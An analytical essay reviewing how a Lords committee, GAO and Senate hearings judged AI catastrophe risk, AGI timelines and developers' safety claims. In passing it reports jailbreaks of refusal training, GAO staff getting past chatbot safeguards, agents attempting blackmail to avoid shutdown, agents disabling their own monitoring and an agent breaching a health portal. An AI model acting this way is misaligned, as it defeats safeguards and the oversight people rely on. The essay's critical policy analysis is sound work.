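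The committee was harsher in the executive summary, where it wrote that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". Members did not use the word "exaggerated" in the seven paragraphs on the subject, where they called the danger "highly disputed" and found no consensus on its long-term likelihood. Busy ministers and journalists often read only the summary, so this is probably the verdict most of them saw.

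### The evidence on catastrophe

The committee described three ways a catastrophe might happen. First, a model could help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent. Members mentioned the experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Stuart Russell had cited to the US Senate, but added that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. Second, hackers could build AI agents that improved and copied themselves. Research cited by the committee suggested that no such agents existed yet, though developers were making progress on their components. Third, a model built into the electricity grid or a military planning system could fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to find out why.

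These scenarios show how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely one is. On likelihood, the committee wrote that most of its evidence suggested catastrophes were "less likely within the next three years". The footnote lists two questions from a hearing and written evidence from three AI developers (Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind), the Royal Academy of Engineering, and the government's technology department.

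Witnesses had mostly accused such companies of exaggerating danger, but here the committee used company evidence to play it down. The evidence may still be right, since the companies knew more than anyone about their next models, and their leaders could sincerely believe that AI might one day threaten humanity but would not kill thousands of people by 2027. They also had a reason to be reassuring, because a government that expected a catastrophe within three years might stop them releasing models. The committee did not quote any of the five on this point or say what each had argued, so readers cannot tell whether any of them estimated a probability or simply said that existing models were not capable enough.

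The hearing is a poor source for the claim. In the two questions the committee cited, its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Russell and Phil Blunsom about existential risk. Neither man mentioned the chance of a smaller catastrophe within three years, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript of 19 September 2023.

Baroness Harding then asked about dangers that were already emerging or could emerge within one to three years. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said his company saw "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the attacks it dealt with, and he rated the increase in cyber risk as small to moderate. Russell said some US national security officials worried about terrorists using AI to develop biological weapons. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but his research group had got round this training by adding a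 string of gibberish to a question, and an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower also worked.

Together, these answers suggest that attackers were not yet doing much with AI, and that the safeguards would not stop them if they tried. That gives some support to a low estimate for 2024 but less for 2026.

The committee's wording also became firmer between the evidence and the conclusion, changing from "less likely" to "not likely" by paragraph 140. "Less likely" is a comparison, presumably with the everyday crimes described a few pages earlier, and an event can be much less likely than a phishing email and still be quite probable.

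### The evidence on existential risk

Blunsom was chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells language models, and a professor at Oxford. The committee quoted him as saying that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models", but left out the rest of the sentence. In the transcript, he said he saw no risk strong enough to need a national response on the level of those to nuclear proliferation and climate change. Someone could agree with that and still think the risk deserved substantial work. He was also talking only about language models, whereas the committee's main scenario involved "hyper intelligent AI" that people had built into important systems and could no longer control.

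The committee also relied on *written evidence (LLM0074)* by Bean, Kirk and colleagues, six researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. It quoted their view that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. The researchers had no product to sell, so their evidence is good support for the committee's statement that no system with those capabilities existed. But it describes AI in 2023 and is only indirect evidence about 2033.

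Russell largely agreed with Blunsom about the models of the day. He thought they were "a piece of the puzzle" and that the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could look 60 or 70 moves ahead. For a robot that has to send its motors a thousand commands a second, that many steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People can plan further ahead because they plan in layers. They decide to attend a committee meeting, for example, and work out later which foot to move first. Russell said AI researchers did not really know how to reproduce this, though many groups were making rapid progress.

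Russell then said that some of his "distinguished colleagues" thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. Five years from that hearing is September 2028, well within the decade that the committee considered almost safe. His own estimate was more conservative, but he "could not say with any certainty that it will take more than 20 years". He named none of the colleagues and gave no reasons for their view, so members could fairly have given it little weight, but their report included his estimate without mentioning theirs.

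Russell also described a danger that would not need superintelligence. AI systems in conversation with hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths, a committee member, told him this had "frightened the life out of me". Russell's evidence was that simple pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high together without communicating. That shows machines can coordinate without anyone intending it, but coordinating prices is very different from provoking a war.

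The only number in the discussion of likelihood came from a government paper of October 2023. According to the committee, "some surveys of industry respondents" gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while others thought this unlikely and were not concerned. The committee did not name the surveys, say how many people had answered them, or explain what "human-level" meant. The figure is also an estimate of when a capability might arrive, not of how likely it is to cause a disaster.

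### The verdicts in numbers

British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary for probability, which Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current version, called the probability yardstick, which ties seven sets of terms to percentage ranges.

The committee used several of these terms, including "remote chance", "realistic possibility", "highly likely" and "almost certain". But it did not mention the probability yardstick in its chapter on trends or in its discussion of catastrophic and existential risk. The "helpful yardstick" it referred to was the risk register's scale of damage. The percentages below are therefore what an intelligence analyst would mean by these terms, and members may have meant something less precise.

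| Committee's verdict | Range on the yardstick | Implied chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| "Remote chance" of existential risk, with no date | Above 0% to about 5% | Up to about 5% |
| "Almost certain" not within three years | About 95% to just under 100% | Up to about 5% by February 2027 |
| "Highly likely" not within a decade | About 80% to 90% | About 10% to 20% by February 2034 |
| Catastrophe "not likely" within three years | Not a yardstick term ("unlikely" is about 25% to 35%) | Unclear |

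The first and third rows conflict. An event is at least as likely to happen eventually as it is to happen within ten years, so if the overall chance is remote, the chance by 2034 cannot be 10% to 20%. An analyst who thought the overall chance was remote would also have written that the event was "almost certain" not to happen within the decade.

The two dated verdicts can be consistent. A 5% chance over three years is about 1.7% a year, which at a constant rate would come to about 16% over ten years. The undated "remote chance" would then be the mistake. Alternatively, members may have used "highly likely" in its everyday sense, which covers 97% as well as 85%. The choice of reading matters because a minister might reasonably leave a 2% risk to specialists but would have to treat a 20% chance of losing control of the world by 2034 as an emergency.

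The verdict on catastrophe is even vaguer. If "not likely" meant "unlikely" on the yardstick, the committee was putting the chance of more than 1,000 deaths by 2027 at roughly one in three. It can hardly have meant that, since it also wrote that there was "no cause for panic". In ordinary English, though, "not likely" could mean any probability below one half.

The 10% survey figure allows a rough test of the ten-year verdict. If only AI of at least human level could cause an existential catastrophe, a catastrophe by 2035 could be no more likely than such AI by 2035. It would usually be much less likely, because the AI would also have to escape human control and do enormous harm by then. The table multiplies the chance of such AI by the chance that it would then do both. All the inputs except the 10% are invented.

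| Chance of human-level AI by 2035 | Catastrophe follows by 2035 in 5% of cases | In 20% of cases | In 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 6% | 15% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |

With the survey figure, every result is 5% or less, so the committee could have been more confident about the decade than it was. Its verdict could hold even if that figure were much too low. Someone who saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2035 could still call it "highly likely" that no existential catastrophe would occur by then, unless they thought such AI had a more than 40% chance of causing one. Russell's example of a war brought about by persuasion is an exception, since it might not need human-level AI.

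But this does not show that concerns about existential risk are exaggerated. The committee's evidence counts strongly against the claim that AI will probably kill everyone by 2029, but it has little bearing on Yoshua Bengio's worry that governments might not have enough time to prepare for human-level AI. To show that this worry was exaggerated, the committee would have needed an estimate of the risk after 2034, and it had written that there was no consensus on one. Calling the concerns exaggerated is easier to defend if members were judging priorities rather than probability, and meant that the subject was getting too much of ministers' time.

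### No warning indicators

After its verdict on catastrophe, the committee wrote that there were "no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities", which it called an "intelligence blind spot". The finding came from Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, who told members that officials understood the warning signs of a pandemic well but had not yet spelled out any for the worst AI risks. OpenAI wrote that the science of measuring such risks was "still nascent".

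Two experts contrasted AI safety with safety in aviation and nuclear power. John McDermid, a professor at York, explained that aviation engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. When a computer failure disrupted British air traffic in 2014, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. He did not believe anyone could yet analyse language models in this way. Russell said a nuclear regulator could demand proof that a reactor would fail no more than once in 10 million years, but AI developers could not even guarantee that a model would not copy itself.

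The committee could reasonably base a low estimate of the risk on what models could do in 2023 and how many obstacles an attacker still faced. It could not base the estimate on the absence of warnings, because with no warning system in place, a danger could develop unnoticed. The estimate would also need checking again with each new model.

The committee's forecast of AI progress makes the low estimate harder to defend. The committee saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in ability, which on the yardstick means a chance of 40% to just under 50%. If the chance of a leap was 45%, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.5% if one leap in ten led to a catastrophe, and 15% if one in three did. The committee had no evidence about this proportion, and it is hard to see how anyone could have got it without warning indicators.

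Intelligence analysts deal with this problem by giving a confidence rating of high, moderate or low alongside the probability. According to the UK government, the rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A rating can also show how easily new evidence could change the judgment. Ministers would have learned more from "unlikely, with low confidence" than they did from "not likely".

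The committee's recommendations fit this uncertainty better than its verdict does. It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the engineering routes to a catastrophe and the warning indicators "as an immediate priority". It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

### The case for putting present harms first

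The committee had good reasons to concentrate on problems that were already harming people. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse images online, had confirmed that people were using AI to make realistic ones. Lyric Jain, the head of a company that counters disinformation, estimated that a campaign like Russia's in the 2016 US election, which had cost at least $10 million, could now cost about $1,000. In his company's tests, models had refused only 15% of requests for disinformation. Ministers declined to give details when the committee asked whether they were expanding their work on such threats.

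The committee also feared that Britain would fall behind economically. It thought the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". McLean partly accepted this criticism. According to UK Parliament, she said she could see where the comment came from, because her part of government had spent so much of the summer preparing for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

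In her May 2024 letter to ministers, Stowell dated the shift to between April 2023 and January 2024. She contrasted about £400 million for the AI Safety Institute with a failed series of meetings on copyright. The government's figure for the institute was £100 million. Even at the lower figure, she was right that ministers had put far more effort into safety than into copyright. But work on present and future risks does not always compete for money. A safeguard that gibberish prompts cannot bypass would help against both fraudsters today and terrorists later, as would the mandatory tests the committee wanted.

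The government replied to Stowell on 17 April 2024, answering all 14 of the committee's points on risk together. Ministers wrote that they took the risks, including catastrophic ones, "very seriously". A new central team was building a register of AI risks and working to make it consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment, much as the committee had asked. The reply describes catastrophic risks as ones that could lead to "widespread and extreme impacts", but does not quantify them in deaths or pounds. The AI Safety Institute would study misuse, loss of control and harm to society.

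Ministers did not say whether they agreed that existential concerns were exaggerated, and did not promise to publish warning indicators. They accepted that the most capable models would eventually need mandatory rules but refused to "rush to regulate" before they understood the risks. Waiting is reasonable only if they understand the risks before the danger arises, which is why the indicators mattered. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote again on 16 May and called the government's approach "balanced". She did not mention existential risk in the letter, which UK Parliament published.

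### The Lords debate of November 2024

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after a change of government. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records two serious objections to the verdicts, one from a member of the committee.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that the committee had given existential risk seven of the report's 259 paragraphs. He had talked to Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize and believed that people might lose control of AI. When Strasburger asked him for the good news, Hinton said, "It's a good time to be 76". Strasburger did not want to rely on the committee's hope that concern would decline. He also did not find three years of safety very reassuring, which was a little unfair because he left out the committee's verdict on the following seven years.

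Strasburger's best argument, which did not depend on Hinton's authority, was a comparison he quoted from Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, between protection against global disasters and fire insurance. Most people who insure a house do not expect it to burn down, but they pay because they could not afford the loss. If the chance of extinction were only 1%, the average loss would still be about 80 million lives, so a low probability is not enough reason to neglect the risk. The comparison is limited because homeowners know what their policy covers, whereas nobody could tell the Lords how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. This supports spending first on finding out, through the tests and indicators the committee had requested.

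Lord Griffiths said he had dissented at the start of the inquiry, when Michael Wooldridge, the committee's specialist adviser, urged members to take a positive view and not dwell on the negatives. Griffiths was too worried to agree. His hero was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project once Germany was no longer trying to build one, and he wanted to hear from people like Hinton who knew the technology from the inside. Griffiths was speaking a year later, but his account suggests that members heard a case for optimism before they had heard most of the evidence. An adviser may be right to correct alarmist press coverage, but that is different from checking a witness's technical claims.

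Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but still wanted a regulatory response. He noted that the heads of leading AI companies had recognised a risk of extinction.

Stowell told the House that the committee's "overall assessment looks sound". She dismissed predictions of societal collapse as coming from "some of the gloomiest commentators", and argued that the greatest danger was missing AI's opportunities. She also asked for better early warnings of catastrophe, which she thought more urgent as AI systems became able to direct themselves. In her opening speech she did not repeat the claim that existential concerns were exaggerated. Baroness Wheatcroft, another committee member, defended the report's tone and warned against "a climate of fear".

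Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered Strasburger and Griffiths by citing a range of expert opinion. Yann LeCun of Meta thought the fear of AI "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a middle way. LeCun and Hassabis worked for companies that built the models. Vallance did not say which of the three the government believed. He said that officials would keep assessing whether AI might cause harm autonomously, and over what period, a question the committee had tried to settle. He promised binding requirements for the few companies with the most advanced models, but defended the voluntary approach to safety testing as "the correct one".

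### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, two months before the three years ended, nobody had publicly blamed AI for an event in Britain that killed more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. Both of the committee's three-year verdicts therefore looked likely to hold. This is only weak evidence that its reasoning was sound. Britain would have had a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe if the risk had been 5%, and a 70% chance if the risk had been 30%. Someone who had thought those two risk levels equally likely should now put the probability of the lower one at only about 58%.

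AI has also acquired some of the planning ability that Russell said it lacked. METR found that public models could complete 27-hour tasks about half the time. Those tasks need a good deal of planning, though they are far from a plan to overcome human resistance.

Small failures of control have occurred. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that two of the company's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models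 that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. None of this amounts to an existential threat, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation than it was in 2024.

The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a set of basic tasks in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed the tasks, which supports the committee's point about expertise. But the models in that trial were more than a year old by the end of 2026. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated its newer model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Such thresholds are one kind of the warning indicators that McLean said did not exist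 in 2023, but the company that sells the model sets them and decides whether the model has crossed them.

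## GAO's assessments of generative AI, 2023 to 2026

GAO, Congress's auditor, also had to decide how far to rely on what AI companies wrote about their own models. From June 2023 it published a series of papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. GAO interviewed eight leading developers for the series, and in 2026 it tested some chatbots itself. It wrote a good deal about the models' existing capabilities but very little about future ones or when they would arrive.

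### The 2023 paper

GAO's first paper on generative AI, the short introduction *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), came out on 13 June, four weeks after Sam Altman and Gary Marcus testified in the Senate. It described advanced chatbots, virtual assistants and translation tools as "mature" systems in widespread use, and said newer systems had reached more than 100 million users. Popularity is weak evidence of maturity, and the paper also warned that these systems could give believable but false answers.

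GAO made no capability forecast. Its closest statement was that generative AI "may dramatically increase productivity and transform daily tasks across much of society", with no date or amount. It published versions of this sentence in June 2024, April 2025 and July 2025. By July 2025 it had dropped "dramatically" and added "in the near term". GAO did not say in any version whether it thought the change had started.

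GAO also wrote that generative AI systems "are not cognitive and lack human judgment". It did not define "cognitive" or cite a test, and it repeated the claim two years later in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (July 2025), "despite continued growth in capabilities". If "cognitive" refers to human-like understanding, the claim is philosophical and no auditor could verify it. If the claim is that the systems cannot do tasks that require reasoning, it needed evidence, particularly since GAO had by then published a list of tests that developers used to measure reasoning. A busy legislator would probably have found the sentence reassuring either way.

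### The June 2024 assessment

Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey asked for the longer studies that followed. *Generative AI Technology Assessment*, a project page from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessors, lists GAO's three questions about the commercial sector: what technologies made generative AI possible, what practices and constraints shaped its development, and how companies handled training data. None of these questions concerned how quickly the models were improving, which partly explains the lack of a forecast.

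For the first of these studies, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), GAO staff interviewed representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All eight companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. Staff also read the companies' technical documents and searched for research published from 2022 to 2024. They began in July 2023, the month in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the Senate about biological weapons, but the assessment does not mention his forecast.

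GAO reported that models generally perform better as they get larger and as developers train them on more or better data. Training one large model could occupy tens of thousands of processors for months and "may cost several hundred million dollars". GAO said developers might struggle to keep increasing computing power at the current rate because of cost, scarce chips and the difficulty of managing so many processors. POST had listed the same obstacles six months earlier and, unlike GAO, attached a rough date of 2030 to them.

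GAO wrote that larger models may have "emergent" abilities, which people would not predict by extrapolating from smaller models and which may not become apparent until developers have finished or released the model. GAO added in an endnote that some experts attribute this apparent effect to the choice of metrics.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will get all ten right about 11% of the time. If later models get each step right 90% and then 99% of the time, their scores will be about 35% and 90%. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers would show a sudden leap, while a test that marks each step would show steady improvement. The endnote matters to legislators because, if the leaps come from the marking, someone who measures progress in smaller steps may be able to see a dangerous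 ability coming. GAO did not state this consequence or say which explanation it found more convincing.

The assessment also includes a table of about 24 models, showing which types of input each could turn into which types of output, such as text into images. GAO compiled it from public information as of April 2024. The table does not mark Meta's Code Llama or Anthropic's Claude 3 as able to turn text into code, although Meta built Code Llama to do that and Claude 3 could do it too. A brief test of either model would have revealed the mistake. GAO disclosed a similar limit in its chapter on uses in business, education, health care and software, which it based on published research. It wrote that it "did not independently confirm these capabilities" or assess how mature the applications were.

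### Company claims in the October 2024 assessment

GAO spent four months on the second study, *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (October 2024). It interviewed the same eight companies and read their white papers and model cards. A model card is a developer's description of a model, its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. Outside experts commented on a draft.

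GAO found that the companies shared several safety practices. They ran benchmark tests, had teams of specialists from different fields evaluate models before release, monitored how people used the models afterwards, and wrote privacy and safety policies. They also employed "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness. GAO stated that it "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices".

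The paragraph on benchmark tests is a good example of how GAO put together such an account. It has eight sentences and no footnote.

| Sentence, in brief | Where the claim comes from | Whether an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use benchmarks to measure accuracy. | The developers, who "state" it | Yes, from published model cards |
| Benchmarks can help show how harmful a model may be. | One unnamed expert | Not without knowing who the expert is or which tests they meant |
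| The tests cover reasoning, factual accuracy, mathematics and other areas. | The developers' documents | Yes, since GAO names five of the tests |
| Some developers publish scores on exams such as the SAT. | Published results, but GAO names no developer | Yes, with some searching |
| Developers may print rivals' scores to show where their own models do better. | Apparently GAO's own reading of the documents | Yes, by reading the same documents |
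| Some researchers see problems with benchmarks. | Unnamed researchers | Only by finding the research independently |
| There are no common standards, so results can be hard to interpret. | Apparently the same researchers | Partly, by comparing how developers run a test |
| Test questions can leak into the training data. | Apparently the same researchers | Rarely, because developers keep the data secret |

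GAO sensibly reports the developers' claim first, then mentions their commercial motive and gives two reasons to distrust the results. The second reason is serious, because a model trained on the test questions can score highly, just as a student can after seeing the exam paper. But the paragraph gives no scores, so a legislator would learn that companies test their models and that the tests have flaws, without learning how well any model did or how much it improved on the previous one.

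GAO likewise reported that developers did red teaming, but it did not report any results. Several developers told GAO that they tested for risks from weapons, hacking ability and "autonomous replication", meaning a model copying itself without human help. The results could have provided some of the best evidence available on the dangers that Amodei and Stuart Russell had described to the Senate.

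GAO was better at recording what the companies did not disclose. The developers called their training data proprietary and disclosed little beyond the general descriptions in their model cards. Many said, for instance, that they used public information from the internet. They did not disclose how much of the data was under copyright, or share their procedures for making the data comply with their own privacy and safety policies. GAO concluded that it "cannot evaluate the efficacy of those processes". An expert told GAO that transparency about training data had worsened over time. GAO also warned that developers may not advertise their models' weaknesses and may focus on improvements when they release a new version.

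Readers mostly cannot tell which company a claim came from. GAO usually wrote "one developer" or "some developers", and none of its five endnotes cites a document from any of the eight companies. The agency itself should be able to show where each claim came from, because an independent analyst checks each draft against its sources. But a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic or Stability AI had banned users for misuse, for example, would have to ask GAO or redo the research.

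### The 2025 reports on effects and federal use

The third study took much longer, running for 17 months from November 2023 to April 2025, according to EPTA. GAO interviewed officials and researchers in industry and universities, held a meeting of experts, attended conferences and reviewed documents, according to 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water*.

GAO's *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (April 2025) described the technology's benefits and risks as "unknown or unclear". Definitive statements about the risks to people were difficult, it said, because the technology was changing rapidly and developers did not disclose some key technical information. Congress could do something about the lack of disclosure. Senator Markey had already introduced a bill in February 2024 to create standards for measuring and reporting AI's environmental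 effects, according to his office's *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts*. GAO's policy options included better reporting by companies, though the agency noted that they might not want to release such information.

404 Media quotes estimates from GAO's environmental chapter that training OpenAI's GPT-3 emitted 552 metric tons of carbon and that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B emitted 8,930, about 16 times as much. It also quotes GAO's statement that new data centres often need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, enough for 80,000 to 800,000 households. That statement is almost word for word the same as one published by EPRI, an electricity research institute. Because of GAO's reputation as an auditor, readers can mistake a figure it has only repeated for its own finding.

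GAO cited the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 4% of US electricity in 2022 and could use 6% in 2026. It could have reported a prediction about AI's abilities in the same way, with a date and a named source. Electricity forecasts are more reliable, because utilities have long records of demand and data centres take time to build, but naming the forecaster helps readers judge both kinds.

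GAO could check the figures in the fourth report in the series, published in July 2025, because it had a right to the underlying information. Federal agencies have to list their uses of AI each year. GAO reviewed the lists from 11 agencies for duplicates and gaps, and checked with officials which entries were generative AI. It counted 32 generative AI uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024, and reported them under the heading "Generative AI Use is Escalating Rapidly".

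The rise is less dramatic when the 282 entries are broken down by stage. Of these, 84 had got no further than a written purpose and requirements, and agencies were still buying or developing another 75. The remaining 123 had reached testing or gone beyond it, including some that agencies had retired or were retiring. Readers can make this correction because GAO published the breakdown, but they could not do the same for the companies' claims about safety testing in the October 2024 study.

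### AI agents and a forecast for 2028

In September 2025 GAO published a two-page *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out a task as well as produce content. An agent might process a customer's refund, for example, where an ordinary chatbot would only explain how to get one. GAO wrote that current agents were limited to specific purposes such as software development, and cited a study in which the best agent completed only about 30% of software development tasks on its own.

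The paper contains two predictions. GAO predicted in its own voice that increasingly agentic AI would handle harder tasks in a wider range of fields. This capability forecast is unusually confident for GAO, but it has no date and is nearly true by definition, since GAO was describing agents as systems that can do complex tasks. GAO attributed the second prediction, that agents "may make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028", to "one organization".

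The 2028 forecast has a number and a date but is still hard to use. GAO did not name the organisation that made it, so readers cannot tell whether it sells AI agents or how its earlier forecasts turned out. There is no agreed way to count decisions at work, either. If an agent sorts 1,000 emails while a manager decides to close a factory, the agent has made nearly all the decisions but not the important one. The forecast is also about how much employers will use agents, which depends on price, law and trust as well as the agents' ability.

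GAO mentioned a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. It also warned that many existing evaluation methods were unsuitable for agents because they did not account for how an agent interacts with other systems. It did not say who ran the blackmail test or how often the behaviour occurred, so a reader could reasonably assume that it was either rare or common.

### Work published in 2026

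GAO's 2026 publications were mostly about the use of AI and competition between countries. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit of federal purchasing, still measured the growth in agencies' use of AI from 2023 to 2024. In May GAO published a framework for comparing the United States with other countries in AI. It groups the relevant factors under science and technology, human capital, governance and the economy, and sets out steps for choosing outcomes, selecting indicators, analysing data and developing policy options. An analyst could use it to track American progress over time, but GAO did not use it to predict when anyone would build AGI.

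GAO's method changed most in a study it released on 18 November. Its staff had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring, and GAO reported that the staff got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. Two years earlier, GAO had described the companies' safeguards without evaluating them. Now it had its own evidence that they could fail, so members no longer had to rely on claims from companies or their critics. GAO noted that the information was not new, so the test is better evidence about safeguards and speed than about whether AI can provide dangerous knowledge that people could not find elsewhere.

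Two days later GAO published a technology assessment on hacking, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). It described an emerging trend of attacks in which AI agents carry out several stages with little human input. In one example, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services in a widespread attack. GAO took its examples from industry reporting, so it was again relying on companies, some of which may sell protection against the attacks they describe. The assessment's product page lists more AI testing environments among the policy options.

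The National Academies, which help GAO find experts, went further on the same subject. In their rapid consultation *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, experts judged that advances in AI were likely to favour attackers in the near term. The forecast gives a direction and a rough period, though no percentage. It would be more useful than a list of past attacks to a member deciding whether to pay for better defences this year or wait.

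### The value of a documented record

The best argument for GAO's approach is that it keeps to claims an auditor can support. GAO could show that a company had written a certain sentence, that an agency had listed a certain project, or that a chatbot had given a certain answer, but not that AGI would arrive in 2030. If it had printed the companies' forecasts, it would have made them more credible, which might have helped those companies raise money or influence regulation. Stating clearly that developers will not disclose something also gives Congress a reason to demand it, whether or not members expect rapid progress.

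The approach has a serious drawback in a field that changes within months. GAO took 11 months to complete its first assessment and 17 to complete its third, and companies released new models throughout both periods. GAO was also inconsistent in its caution. It declined to repeat the dates that executives and academics had given the Senate, but stated without citing a source that AI systems are not cognitive. A member of Congress deciding whether to start work on a law would find many reasons for uncertainty in GAO's papers but almost nothing about how much time Congress had to act.

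The 30% figure from September 2025 is a fair test of both arguments. GAO did not name the study, so readers could not easily find out how later agents did on the same tasks. Other measurements suggest that the figure was soon out of date. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 85% on Amazon's coding test, but the two tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap between the scores does not measure progress.

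METR's task lengths are more useful because they follow one kind of measurement over time. They rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. At a constant rate of growth, they would have increased about tenfold in the 14 months after GAO's paper came out. A member of Congress who read the paper late in 2026 and believed that agents failed at most software work would have been badly out of date.

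GAO had good reason to print the figure, because it was specific enough for readers to recognise that later results had overtaken it. The phrase "may dramatically increase productivity" is too vague to check that way. But the main advantage of documented evidence is that other people can look it up, and GAO lost that advantage by leaving out the study's name. It also printed only one score. Adding the best agent's score from a year earlier would have shown members a trend without requiring GAO to predict anything.

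The June 2024 cost figure of "several hundred million dollars" is harder to test. It falls between the roughly $100 million Ben Brooks had given the Lords committee for GPT-4 and Epoch's forecast of at least $600 million for later models. Even in December 2026, there was no reliable public figure for the cost of a single model. GAO could ask the companies for one, but in its interviews for the 2024 studies it depended on what they chose to tell it.

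## Congress and artificial general intelligence, 2024 to 2026

GAO gave Congress no date for AGI in its published work. But from September 2024, members heard about AGI from former insiders at AI companies, a commission on China, and a RAND researcher, none of whom had to follow GAO's rules.

### Former insiders in the Senate

The Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman and Amodei in 2023 held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" on 17 September 2024. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) lists Helen Toner, William Saunders, the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell and the policy adviser David Evan Harris among the witnesses. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Altman, and Saunders spent three years on the company's technical staff.

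In written testimony, Helen Toner (2024) told senators that policymakers often treated AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers trying to build it were entirely serious. She said many of them thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as companies trying to build it.

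Toner's account counts against the idea that talk of AGI was only advertising, since engineers have little reason to keep up a sales pitch among themselves. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and many of them own shares in that company. She would probably have found short forecasts there even if AGI were 50 years away. She also did not put numbers on "many" and "some", so senators could not tell whether the one-to-three-year group was a tenth of the field or half.

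As Toner described it, the researchers' reasoning was much like Amodei's in 2023. They had seen more than ten years of steady improvement and expected it to continue. The people who built ChatGPT saw it as one step in that improvement, though it looked like a sudden leap to outsiders.

Toner wrote that she did not know how long people had to prepare, and that there was no "high-quality, neutral methodology to adjudicate between views". She did not ask senators to accept any of the forecast dates. Her proposals were meant to be useful whichever forecast was right, because they would let Congress notice rapid progress without having predicted it. Developers would have to disclose their capability tests, internal use of models and real-world incidents. The government would pay for research into measuring AI, license independent auditors and protect whistleblowers.

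Saunders was more willing to give a date. According to an opinion article in TIME, he thought AGI might be as little as three years away, which would mean 2027. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) uses OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Toner had defined it more loosely, as AI roughly as smart as a human. An economist could at least try to check OpenAI's definition against a list of jobs, but it is hard to see how anyone would check Toner's.

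Saunders also testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Former insiders are most valuable for this kind of evidence, which Saunders knew first-hand and a serving executive would have had good reason not to mention.

Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that the witnesses did not have the same "vested interest in painting that rosy picture" as executives. He was right about their accounts of how the companies behaved, but less so about their testimony on when AGI would arrive. Although Toner had no product to sell, she was mostly reporting the forecasts of the executives' own staff, who did. Her knowledge was also becoming dated, since she had left the board ten months earlier.

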